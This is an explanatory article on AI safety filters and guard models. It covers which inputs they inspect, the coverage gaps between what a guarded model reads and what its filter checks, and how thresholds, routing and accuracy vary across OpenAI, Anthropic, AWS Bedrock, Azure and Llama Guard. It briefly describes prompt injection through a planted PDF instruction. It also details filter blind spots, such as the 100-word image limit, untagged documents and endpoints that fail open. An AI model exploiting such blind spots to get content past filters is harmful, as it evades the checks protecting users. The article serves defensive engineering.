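# Which inputs AI safety filters can inspect, and how filters and models are updated

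## What a safety filter does and where it sits

A safety filter is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block harmful content. It is separate from the guarded model, which is the model that answers the user. An input filter checks a request before the guarded model answers it, and an output filter checks what the guarded model produces. Most filters are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort content into categories. The AI company Anthropic uses several classifiers with its large general-purpose model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs during a conversation.

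Some filters are themselves language models, called guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and runs on a single graphics processor. It labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. Those categories come from a policy, the written rules for what a filter should flag. Meta's default policy has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to elections, and a developer can rewrite them.

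Filters work alongside an older defence, training the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Before May 2025, Anthropic relied on refusal training as its baseline protection against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it added classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, but only for content related to these weapons. By September 2026, its newer models also had classifiers for hacking, help with building rival AI models, and attempts to extract a model's private reasoning.

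### One request from start to finish

Suppose a gardener types "How much of this can I use near a well?" and attaches a photo of a pesticide bottle and a PDF of the manufacturer's safety sheet. The service combines these into one request, often with earlier messages, stored notes about the user and web search results.

The input filter runs next, and services differ in how much of this bundle it receives. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* (information from September 2026), its classifiers check every request and review everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A paragraph in the safety sheet could therefore trigger the filter even though the gardener typed nothing objectionable. A filter's coverage is the set of things it examines, and a coverage gap is content that the guarded model reads but the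 filter does not. If a filter checked only the typed question, the photo and the PDF would be a coverage gap.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which the PDF's author plants instructions in it to redirect the AI model, for example to send the gardener's personal details to a stranger. These instructions need not mention weapons, violence or any other harmful topic on a filter's list, so a filter that checks only for those topics can scan the whole PDF without flagging it.

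Services respond differently when a filter finds something. The mildest response is a flag, which records the finding without blocking anything. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free filter for developers, explains that the guarded model still generates its answer while the filter reports on the input and the output. The developer then decides whether to hide the answer, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. If the filter can't complete a check, the developer receives an error instead of a score and must decide whether to withhold the answer or show it unchecked.

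A filter can also take the stronger step of blocking a request. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude, says that a blocked request is labelled as a refusal, usually with the name of the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The filter can act before the guarded model produces any text or partway through its answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer received before the block.

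A gentler alternative to blocking a request is to hand it to a weaker model, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which has figures from September 2026, biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar approach from early 2026, when the company routed suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. If the gardener's request is rerouted, she gets a notice of the switch and an answer from the weaker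 model, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. On Opus 5, Anthropic's filters block attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of rerouting them.

If the input filter lets the request through, the guarded model reads the question, the photo and the PDF and starts to write. It can still decline, because it was trained to refuse some requests. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal have the same label, but a separate field identifies the classifier that caused a block.

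The output filter then checks the answer. Anthropic's classifiers can interrupt an answer midway, while OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the full answer exists. An application that shows the gardener each word as the model writes it will therefore have shown the whole answer before any OpenAI score comes back. Output filters also differ in what they inspect. Llama Guard 4 judges an answer together with the message that led to it, which makes it an exchange classifier in that role. Activation probes, a newer kind of filter, read the guarded model's internal numerical states.

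OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how much each checkpoint contributes in the company's image generator. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and collected 685 images that broke its rules. The check on the prompt would have caught 77.2% of them, the check on the image would have caught 87.3%, and at least one of the two would have caught 96.1%. Each checkpoint would have caught some images that the other missed, which is a practical reason to use both.

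### From content to score to decision

A classifier usually gives content a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher number means greater confidence that the content belongs to a harmful category. The filter flags or blocks content that scores above a set threshold and lets the rest pass.

OpenAI's guide includes real scores for a single frame from a war film. The filter gave it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged only the first category. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on the policy. It is correct under OpenAI's policy, because its violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, but a film review website would probably want to keep the picture.

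A filter can let harmful content through, which is a miss, or flag harmless content, which is a false positive. In an invented example, a classifier scores six requests about pesticides. The three harmful requests score 0.95, 0.65 and 0.40, and the three harmless ones score 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.60 flags the requests at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.65. This produces one false positive (the harmless request at 0.70) and one miss (the harmful request at 0.40). The miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 removes the miss but adds a second false positive, while raising it to 0.75 removes the false positive but adds a second miss. No threshold gets all six right, because one harmless request scores higher than two of the harmful ones. That would require a classifier that scores every harmful request above every harmless one.

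False positives are a bigger problem in practice than this example suggests, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will stop about 10,000 harmless requests and catch at most 100 harmful ones.

Anthropic accepts many false alarms on purpose. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, calls this extra coverage a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a June 2026 exchange in which the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Anthropic saw about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than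 with Fable 5.1 in early trials. That figure counts all blocks, not only the false positives named in the title, so the drop could reflect fewer false alarms, more missed harmful requests, or both.

Miss rates also need care, because the result depends on which total one divides by. In OpenAI's test of its image generator, 27 images got past both checks, which is 3.9% of the images that broke the rules and 0.9% of all 3,112 images in the test. Only the 3.9% is a miss rate for the filters, because the 0.9% also depends on how often the image model produced something harmful.

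### The filter and the model's own training

Model-side safety is the guarded model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. It comes from training and is stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. A filter has its own weights and training data, and a company can add, replace or omit it without changing the guarded model.

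Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 includes the safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not, and that only a small number of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 at the launch in June 2026. The two products differ in what they will do for a hacker largely because of software around the model. One filter can also guard several models, as with Llama Guard 4, which Meta offers for use with both its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models.

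A developer has to train the model further to strengthen model-side safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later offline detection as three layers of defence, and attributes an improvement in the trained refusals to new training techniques. In the test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) that sought forbidden help with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection. Neither the refusal rates nor the prompt injection result measures how well a filter works.

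In OpenAI's image generator, the model's training can make up for filters that miss more violations. The generator has an instant mode and a thinking mode, and OpenAI trained the model behind thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe images. In the company's adversarial test, 22.0% of the images from instant mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode. The filters missed 3.9% of the violations in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode, but thinking mode had fewer violations to catch, so the share of safe outcomes was almost the same, at 99.1% in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Judged by the filters' miss rate alone, thinking mode would look less safe than instant mode.

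### Whether a filter reads, how well it judges, and what changes

A safety filter may not read every type of input, and it may check some types for only certain categories of harm. As of a late-2026 version of its guide, OpenAI's moderation filter accepts text and images but does not classify audio. It checks for harassment, hate and several other categories only in text. A picture sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories, which can look like a clean result even though the filter never checked the picture for that content. Developers can tell the difference because the filter also reports which input types each score applies to. For the war-film frame, the list under "hate" is empty.

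A filter's accuracy on the content it reads varies a lot by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results on text for each category as an area under the precision-recall curve. This figure summarises, across all possible thresholds, what share of flagged items belong to the category and what share of the category's items the filter finds. A perfect filter scores 1. The moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, although it reads both kinds of text in full.

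Coverage and accuracy can change in steps, when a company releases a new version or changes a setting such as a threshold. The weights of the filter and the model it guards stay fixed while they are in service, so neither learns from the gardener's question. A chatbot's memory feature may store a note about the gardener, but that adds to what the model reads next time and doesn't change its weights. Because new versions can behave differently, some developers ask for a snapshot, which is a fixed, named version such as "Omni-moderation-2024-09-26". OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that developers who have built their own rules on its scores may need to recalibrate those rules. For example, if a new version gives some content a lower score, a threshold of 0.60 can let through content that it used to stop.

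Filters and the models they guard are also updated on separate schedules. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier around Fable 5, and the guarded model was still Fable 5 the next day. In June, the question "What is protein?" got a normal answer within days of being downgraded, again with no new model in between, so the most likely cause is an adjustment to the filter. OpenAI's guarded models have changed faster than its documented filter. The examples in its moderation guide went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2026, while its June 2026 information sheet still described a moderation model from September 2024. Anyone claiming that filters adapt faster or slower than models therefore has to name the releases being compared and state what each one changed, whether the input types, the categories, the scores, or the guarded model's own refusals.

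## What determines the input types a filter can read

A safety filter can check a photo, a PDF or a voice message only if the filter's interface accepts that type of content and the service sends it there. Software then decodes the file's bytes, an encoder turns the result into numbers, and the classifier scores those numbers for the categories it learned in training. Content can be lost at any of these steps, sometimes without an error message.

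### From bytes to a decision

Suppose the gardener adds a voice message to her question, photo and PDF. The filter's interface, which specifies what other programs can send it, may not accept all of these. Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives developers access to models from several companies. AWS calls Bedrock's filters guardrails, and a developer can use one without a model. AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* lists two kinds of content for such a call, text and images, so there are fields for the question and the photo but not for the voice message or the PDF. A newer Bedrock interface, which returns scores and leaves any blocking to the developer, accepts only text, according to AWS's *Concepts*.

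Routing is the choice of whether to call the filter and which parts of the request to send it. Some companies leave this to a gateway, a program that sits between their application and the AI models and can run filters on the traffic. As of October 28, 2026, the guardrails in Portkey's gateway, since renamed Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, handled only text. The gateway doesn't send images to the filter, so the gardener's photo would reach the guarded model unchecked even if the filter could classify pictures. For input checks, it also sends only the last message in a request. The filter checked each of the gardener's earlier messages when it was the newest, but a document that the application inserts earlier in the request may never be the last message, so the filter may never check it.

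The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare instead uses the type of model to decide what its gateway checks. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, the gateway checks both the prompt and the response for models that generate text, but only the prompt if it can't determine a model's type. An ordinary text answer can therefore go unchecked because the gateway didn't recognise the model that wrote it.

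The same filter can check different inputs depending on the software that sends requests to it. As of November 2026, Bedrock's guardrails did not check tool results (what an outside program, such as a web search, returns to the model) in requests made through Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations with models. Agentgateway, a gateway that can use the same guardrails, sends them tool results by default. It leaves out the arguments a model writes when it calls a tool, unless the developer asks it to include them.

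Decoding turns a file's bytes into pixels, characters or sound samples. A filter that accepts images may still handle only some image formats. AWS's *converse* lists PNG, JPEG, GIF and WebP as the image formats Converse accepts. Bedrock's image filter supports only PNG and JPEG, and it evaluates only the first 100 words of text in a picture, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. If the manufacturer's safety sheet is a scanned PDF, it may contain a picture of each page and no stored text. A decoder that extracts only stored text would then return nothing, so a text filter would have nothing to flag and the sheet could look harmless.

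The encoder turns decoded content into lists of numbers that the classifier can process. For text, a tokenizer splits sentences into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model looks up a list of numbers for each. For pictures, a vision encoder converts small patches of pixels into lists of numbers. A filter with only text and vision encoders can't process sound samples.

The last step is the classifier's score, which may cover fewer categories for some input types, as with OpenAI's filter. For example, Meta limits Llama Guard 4's category for attempts to abuse tools that run code to text. The score can also arrive too late to block anything. When an answer is streamed, OpenAI's moderation scores and Portkey's check both come only after the full answer has been sent.

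### Llama Guard 4 and native encoding

A filter with native encoding has an encoder for each input type it accepts. Llama Guard 4 has encoders for text and images. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the company built the filter from Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it is meant to guard. Scout has layers that contain groups of parameters called experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert, sixteen routed experts, and a router that chooses which of the sixteen to use. Meta deleted the routers and routed experts, kept the shared expert, and did no further general training before training the remaining 12 billion parameters on labelled safety examples.

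The filter uses the same tokenizer and vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and its sibling, Maverick. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that software cuts each picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a copy of the whole picture shrunk to the size of one tile, so the model receives both the detail and the overall view. The encoded picture then joins the text in a single sequence, a design called early fusion. This lets the filter judge the picture and text together, which matters because the meaning of a photo of a pesticide bottle can depend on whether the accompanying question is about wells or a neighbour's dog.

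A filter that shares an encoder with the guarded model is less likely to miss a detail that the model picks up. Meta tells developers to give the filter images at the same resolution and aspect ratio as those they send to Llama 4. But an image that the encoder represents badly could cause errors in both the filter and the guarded model, which weakens the case for counting them as independent defences.

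The filter may misclassify some images even though it encodes them natively. Meta did not design it to classify a picture without text, and the filter does not support pictures made with generative AI. Nothing in the input format marks a picture as AI-generated, so the filter would presumably still return "safe" or "unsafe" for one, and the developer would have no sign that the result was unreliable.

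Meta trained the filter on roughly three text-only examples for each example with images, and the filter did worse with images in Meta's in-house test. When judging models' answers to English text prompts, it caught 69% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. For answers to prompts with a single image, it caught 41% and wrongly flagged 9%. The false positive rates are close, so a stricter standard for flagging probably explains only part of the lower catch rate. The image cases may also have been harder.

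With several images in the prompt, the new filter caught 61% of harmful answers, 20 percentage points more than its predecessor, Llama Guard 3-11B-vision. The older filter could take only one image, so Meta gave it the last one in each prompt. Some of the improvement may come from the new filter receiving all the images. But it also improved by 10 points on prompts with a single image, where both filters received the whole prompt, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

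### Converting content to text first

Developers can also convert content to text and pass the result to a text filter. Character recognition extracts the words in a picture, and speech recognition transcribes a recording. Vasion's *Document Content Analysis & Validation with Bedrock Guardrails* describes a setup in which the customer provides a storage area where software extracts the text and data from each file. A voice model may already transcribe speech. AWS designed Nova Sonic, for example, to produce a live transcript of what the user says, which a developer could send to a text filter.

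Converting an input to text loses any information that isn't in its words. Character recognition would extract the brand name, dose and warnings from the gardener's photo, but would not record that the bottle is standing in a child's sandpit. It would return an empty string for a violent picture with no writing in it. A plain transcript of speech also leaves out the speaker's rhythm and intonation. Nova Sonic adapts its delivery to both, as Strands Agents' *Bedrock Nova Sonic* explains.

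A native encoder preserves the visual scene, but it may lose small text if the image resolution is too low. It also needs labelled examples in every input type. A converter needs fewer labelled examples because the text filter can apply all its existing categories to the converted text. For instance, Llama Guard 4 could check a transcribed screenshot for code abuse, even though it does not apply that category to images.

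The converter's errors add to the filter's own. Suppose character recognition correctly extracts 90% of harmful passages in pictures, and the text filter catches 70% of those. If the other 10% never reach the filter in recognisable form, the combination catches 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the harmful passages, although a test of the text filter alone would give 70%.

The better design therefore depends on the harm. Planted instructions in a PDF are usually words, which can survive conversion to text. Detecting graphic violence usually requires a vision encoder. A service can run both designs. Activation probes are a third design, and they need no encoder of their own.

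### Coverage as a set, worked for Amazon Bedrock

These gaps are easier to compare if M stands for the set of inputs that the guarded model can read in a particular service, and F for the set that the filter examines. The coverage gap is then

M − F = everything that is in M but not in F.

The gap depends on both sets. A filter's ability to read images closes no gap if the guarded model reads only text, and replacing that model with one that also takes video can open a gap even if the filter stays the same. The gap also depends on how finely the inputs are listed. If M and F both contain the single entry "images", no gap appears, but if each file format has its own entry, GIF and WebP pictures fall outside the set that Bedrock's image filter supports.

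AWS's *ContentBlock* gives the kinds of content that Converse accepts, including text, images, documents, audio and video. A developer can tag part of a request for the guardrail to check, and AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock* allows only text and images inside a tag. Subtracting one list from the other gives

{text, image, document, audio, video} − {text, image} = {document, audio, video}.

This subtraction shows what a developer can tag, but not whether Bedrock extracts and checks the text of an untagged PDF, ignores the file or rejects the request. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, as it stood in November 2026, partly answers this. Once a request contains a tag, the guardrail skips everything outside the tags, including any PDF, recording or video, since these can't be tagged. AWS adds that some filters, such as a list of blocked words, can still check untagged content,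 but its example involves only text.

For a request without tags, AWS states that the guardrail assesses the "entire message", which, read literally, would include the gardener's PDF and voice message. However, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the content filters as covering harmful text or images. The coverage report that developers can receive with a checked request, described in *GuardrailCoverage*, has entries only for images and characters of text. These sources do not establish what happens to a document, recording or video in a request without tags.

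| Content in a Converse request | What AWS documents about the guardrail |
|---|---|
| Text in messages | Checks all of it if the messages contain no tags, otherwise mainly the tagged parts |
| Images in messages | Checks PNG and JPEG files under the same tagging rule, if the developer has turned on image filtering |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Checks it only if tagged |
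| Tool results, tool definitions and tool arguments | Does not check them |
| Documents, audio and video | Skips them if the messages contain a tag; treatment otherwise not stated |

Developers can see part of the gap in the coverage report. In one of AWS's examples, the report lists 39 of 72 characters as guarded. Those 39 are a tagged request for heavy metal songs, and the other 33 are an untagged instruction. The report has no entry for documents, audio or video, so a request with an unread PDF might still appear fully covered.

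A developer can test whether a guardrail inspects documents by adding an invented word to its list of blocked words, sending a PDF that contains the word, and seeing whether the input check reports it. A blocked request alone doesn't show that the guardrail inspected the PDF, because the guardrail also checks the answer and might have reacted to the model repeating the word. Until such a test succeeds, it is safer to assume that the guardrail does not inspect documents.

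The set M also differs between models on the same service. According to AWS's *Nova 2 Lite*, Nova 2 Lite reads text, images and video, and supports guardrails. Of those three input types, video is the only one that it's unclear whether guardrails can read. Nova 2 Sonic, a newer version of the voice model, takes speech and text through a different interface. As of August 2026, AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* listed guardrails as unsupported. F is therefore empty for Nova 2 Sonic with guardrails, and the gap is all of M, including plain text, which the same guardrails can read with other models.

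### Why a new input type needs a release

To check voice messages, AWS's guardrails would need a speech encoder or a transcription step, plus labelled recordings to train or test the filter on each category. AWS would also have to recheck the thresholds, because a score of 0.6 may not indicate the same risk for a recording as for a sentence. The interface would need an audio field, and developers would have to update their own software to use it. Transcription would save some work because the text filter's weights could stay the same, but someone would still have to build, test and release the extra step. A fixed filter can't gain audio support just by handling requests.

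AWS added image support to Bedrock's guardrails in stages. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports multimodal toxicity detection for image content (Preview)* (2024) announced a public preview on December 4. A later release let developers apply the misconduct and prompt attack filters to images. In announcing it, AWS acknowledged that a harmful picture could pass undetected when a written description of the same thing would be blocked. Meta added support for several images per prompt with a new model, Llama Guard 4, trained on additional samples that mostly contained two to five images each.

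AWS designed the message format of its newer, text-only interface so that it could add images or documents later without changing the overall structure. But the filter behind the interface would still need a way to read and judge the new content.

The models that filters guard may also gain input types. An older version of AWS's Converse specification listed text, images and documents, and the current version adds audio and video. If a service adds audio to the types its model accepts but not to the types its filter can read, the coverage gap grows even though the filter works as well as before.

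Developers can use settings to change which input types a filter checks between releases, but only among the types the current release supports. Bedrock's guardrails check text by default and images only if a developer turns that option on. The gateway Bifrost has a similar setting for extracting images and sending them to Bedrock's guardrails. Turning on either setting can extend coverage to images the same day, but it can't add support for speech.

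### Passing or refusing what the filter can't read

A service that receives content its filter cannot read must either let it through (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). As of October 2026, Portkey's gateway let requests through without running guardrails at its endpoints (the addresses to which programs send each kind of request) for audio, images, files and batches. A batch is a group of requests submitted together for later processing. It may contain only text, so the same sentence could be checked in a chat but not in a batch.

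Passing input the filter cannot read has a practical justification, since most recordings and files are harmless and a transcription service could not work if it refused all audio. But the guarded model's own training then becomes the main protection on the input side. An output filter may still catch a harmful answer to a spoken request. Some output filters check only the text of the answer, though, so they may not help if instructions planted in a file make the model send the gardener's details elsewhere through a tool.

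Refusing makes more sense where the service doesn't need the content or the possible harm is severe. A bank's text-based help desk, for example, loses little by rejecting audio. A service can also remove the attachment and tell the user, or send the attachment to a human reviewer. Removing attachments shrinks M, which is often quicker than enlarging F with an encoder or converter because the developer doesn't have to wait for the filter's maker.

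A service's records should distinguish inputs that passed the check from inputs that were never checked. When a blocking check fails, Portkey's gateway returns status code 246 if it let the request through anyway and 446 if it denied it. An endpoint that runs no guardrails returns neither code, so an ordinary success code can mean either that the filter found nothing or that no filter ran.

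## Coverage of text and images in deployed filters

A filter that accepts images may check them for fewer kinds of harm than it does text, exclude large files, or read only the beginning of the writing in an image. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, checks for thirteen categories of harm in text but only six in images.

The table below compares it with three other filters. Azure AI Content Safety is the filtering service in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, in a version from about 2024, describes separate checks for text and for images. The Bedrock entries come from AWS's undated documentation for its image filter. Developers can download Llama Guard 4 and run it themselves, unlike the other three filters. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a page in the chipmaker's catalogue of models, lists the model's inputs as text strings and image files. A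 dash means the documentation used here gives no figure.

| | OpenAI moderation model | Bedrock guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of information | Late 2026 | Undated | About 2024 | April 2025 release |
| Longest text | — | — | 10,000 characters | — |
| Image formats | — | PNG, JPEG | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WebP | — |
| Largest image | 20 MB | 4 MB and 8,000 × 8,000 pixels | 4 MB and 2,048 × 2,048 pixels | — |
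| Images per request | — | Up to 20 | — | Several (tests mostly used three) |
| Harm categories in text | 13 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Harm categories in images | 6 | 6 or 4, depending on region | 4 | 13 |

A longer list of categories doesn't necessarily cover more harm, because each company divides harm up differently. Bedrock and Azure check images for hate, and Bedrock's hate category includes hate-group symbols, but OpenAI's filter does not check images for hate. OpenAI, Azure and Llama Guard 4 all have a self-harm category that applies to images, while Bedrock's content filters have none. Bedrock's violence category might catch some self-harm images, but it covers content that threatens or glorifies injury, so a developer running a mental health app shouldn't rely on it to detect self-harm.

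### Seven categories that OpenAI checks only in text

OpenAI's guide lists the input types for each category. In the late-2026 version, the thirteen categories divide as follows.

| Category | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm, self-harm intent, self-harm instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment, threatening harassment | Yes | No |
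| Hate, threatening hate | Yes | No |
| Illicit advice, violent illicit advice | Yes | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |

A picture sent without text scores 0 in the text-only categories, so a photo of a handwritten threat would score 0 for threatening harassment. The filter might still flag the photo for violence, since that category also applies to images.

Adding a caption can make the result harder to interpret. If the caption is "Look what came through my door", the filter returns a genuine harassment score, but that score reflects only the harmless caption because the category doesn't support images. A developer can avoid misreading either score by recording the photo as "not checked" in every category whose list of applied input types doesn't include images.

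The division has not changed since the model's launch. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced image support for the same six categories and said OpenAI was working to extend it to more categories. Two years later, the guide still lists six, and the model's reference page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, shows only one snapshot, dated September 26, 2024.

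Sexual content involving minors is the most serious of the text-only categories. For images, OpenAI offers a separate classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but only to organisations it has approved. It tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to the general moderation model. The moderation scores that developers can request alongside an answer don't include results from the CSAM classifier, so an approved organisation has to send each image in a separate request.

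OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that the general filter is no substitute for dedicated detection, and it recommends perceptual hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It can recognise a known image even after someone has resized or compressed it, but finding new material takes a classifier. Microsoft also rules out using Azure AI Content Safety to detect illegal images of child exploitation, so a service that hosts users' pictures needs a specialised tool whichever of the two general filters it uses.

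### How much of a picture Bedrock and Azure examine

Developers turn on image checking in Bedrock's guardrails one category at a time. AWS's sample code turns it on for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, but checks only text for misconduct and prompt attacks. A guardrail copied from the sample therefore doesn't check images for planted instructions.

The available categories also depend on the AWS region where the guardrail runs. In Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo, the image filter is generally available and supports all six categories. In eight other regions, including Ireland, London and Singapore, it is in preview and supports only the four categories in the sample code. A company that moved its application from Frankfurt to Ireland would lose two categories of image checking, even with the same filter and model.

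Each category has one strength setting that applies to both text and images. If a developer raises the setting to catch more violent images, the filter will also flag more violent text. One way to avoid this is to create a second guardrail that checks only images.

Bedrock's limit of 100 words per image matters most for photographed documents. If the gardener photographs a page of the manufacturer's safety sheet with 400 words on it, the filter evaluates

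100 ÷ 400 = 25% of the words.

The chance of reading a whole passage is slightly lower. A 20-word passage can start at any of 381 positions on the page. It falls entirely within the first 100 words in 81 of those positions (21%) and entirely outside them in 281 (74%). In the other 19 (5%), the filter reads only part of the passage. These figures assume that every position is equally likely, which may not be true of real documents.

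The filter may still judge the page as a picture, but that won't catch harmful wording in the other 300 words. A developer could cut the photo into four pieces of at most 100 words each. Each request can include 20 images, so this method could cover up to 2,000 words, although a cut might split a sentence. The developer could also extract the words with character recognition and send them to the guardrail as text.

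Bedrock can therefore detect an instruction planted in the gardener's photo only if the guardrail runs in one of the four regions with full support, and the developer turns on images for the prompt attack category and tags the photo as user input. The photo must also be a PNG or JPEG within the size limits, with the instruction among its first 100 words.

Microsoft has a second Azure check that examines an image and its accompanying text together. *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024) announced it as a preview in September 2024. According to Microsoft's guide to that preview version, the service recognises up to 1,000 characters of writing in the image and ignores the rest. At six characters per English word, including the space, that is about 167 words, or 42% of the 400-word page. The developer can also turn character recognition off, which stops the service from extracting any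 writing.

The joint check accepts images of up to 7,200 × 7,200 pixels, while the separate image check accepts only 2,048 × 2,048. A 12-megapixel phone photo, typically about 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, fits the joint check but must be shrunk for the image check, which can make small print unreadable. The joint check accepts only 1,000 characters of text alongside the image, a tenth of the text check's limit, so a long message with a photo may need both the joint check and the text check. The service analyses only the first frame of an animated image.

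### How accurate filters are on the content they accept

Filter tests often report a figure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, so it equals 1 minus the miss rate. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which the two parts were far apart. On sexually explicit images made by AI, OpenAI's moderation model had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 30.4% at a threshold of 0.5. The F1 is therefore

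2 × 0.982 × 0.304 ÷ (0.982 + 0.304) = 0.46, or 46%.

An ordinary average of the two would be 64%. F1 is lower because it stays close to the lower number, so a filter can't get a high score by flagging only the most obvious cases.

Sexual content is one of the six categories that OpenAI checks in images, yet the filter missed about 70% of these pictures. The filters tested had trouble at every threshold, and the researchers suggested that they had learned mostly from real photographs. OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet reports accuracy on text only, so developers can't use its high score for sexual content to predict how the filter will do on images.

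*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the French AI company Mistral, introduced a guard model with 3 billion parameters that accepts text, an image or both. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, and the model answers with a score between 0 and 1. The researchers compared it with ten other guard models on sixteen public benchmarks (standard sets of labelled examples) and flagged anything that scored above 0.5. They had not used any of the benchmarks' test examples in training.

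Shieldstral's average F1 was 84.9% on text and 83.8% on images and image-text pairs. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives several rivals' averages. On text, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard also scored 84.9%, while Qwen3Guard scored 84.0%, Nemotron-3.5-Safety 83.3%, Llama Guard 4 69.1% and ShieldGemma 54.7%. On images and image-text pairs, OmniGuard was next best at 77.6%, and LlavaGuard scored 71.6%.

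Shieldstral's averages for text and images are close, but they don't show that it handles both almost equally well, because they come from different tests, which may not be equally hard. The thirteen text benchmarks contain about 87,000 samples, while the three with images contain 3,757. Two of those three, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's own benchmark, consist of images without a user's question, so the 83.8% average mostly measures performance on images alone.

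Text scores also differ widely between languages. On the two multilingual benchmarks, Shieldstral's F1 for judging prompts was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian, so the 84.9% text average is a poor guide for a service in Jakarta. Scores also vary by type of harm. In a separate text test that Mistral designed around 52 narrow categories, Shieldstral scored 97.3% on child endangerment but only 72.6% on the broader group that contains genocide and violent threats.

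A filter can also score lower in a comparison because it follows a different policy from the one the test uses. LlavaGuard had the highest score on its own benchmark, 81.4%, despite its lower average. Meta leaves competitors out of its published results for Llama Guard 4 because they don't follow the policy it trained the filter on. On Meta's in-house test, which uses that policy, Llama Guard 4's F1 ranged from 38% on prompts with one image to 61% on English text. These scores aren't comparable with the 69.1% in Mistral's tests, but they show that matching the policy doesn't guarantee a high score.

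*SingGuard* (2026) tested guard models on images with no text and reported an even lower score. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older Meta filter, had an F1 of 0.25% on detecting weapons and about 19% on violence. Llama Guard 4 scored well below 70% on most image sets. Calvi and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama Guard 4 and attributed it to the filter's focus on conversations. For example, Meta's policy prohibits helping someone commit a violent crime, and a photo of a weapon doesn't necessarily do that. The near-zero score is good evidence against using the older filter to screen a photo library for weapons, but weak evidence about how it handles a dangerous question with a photo attached.

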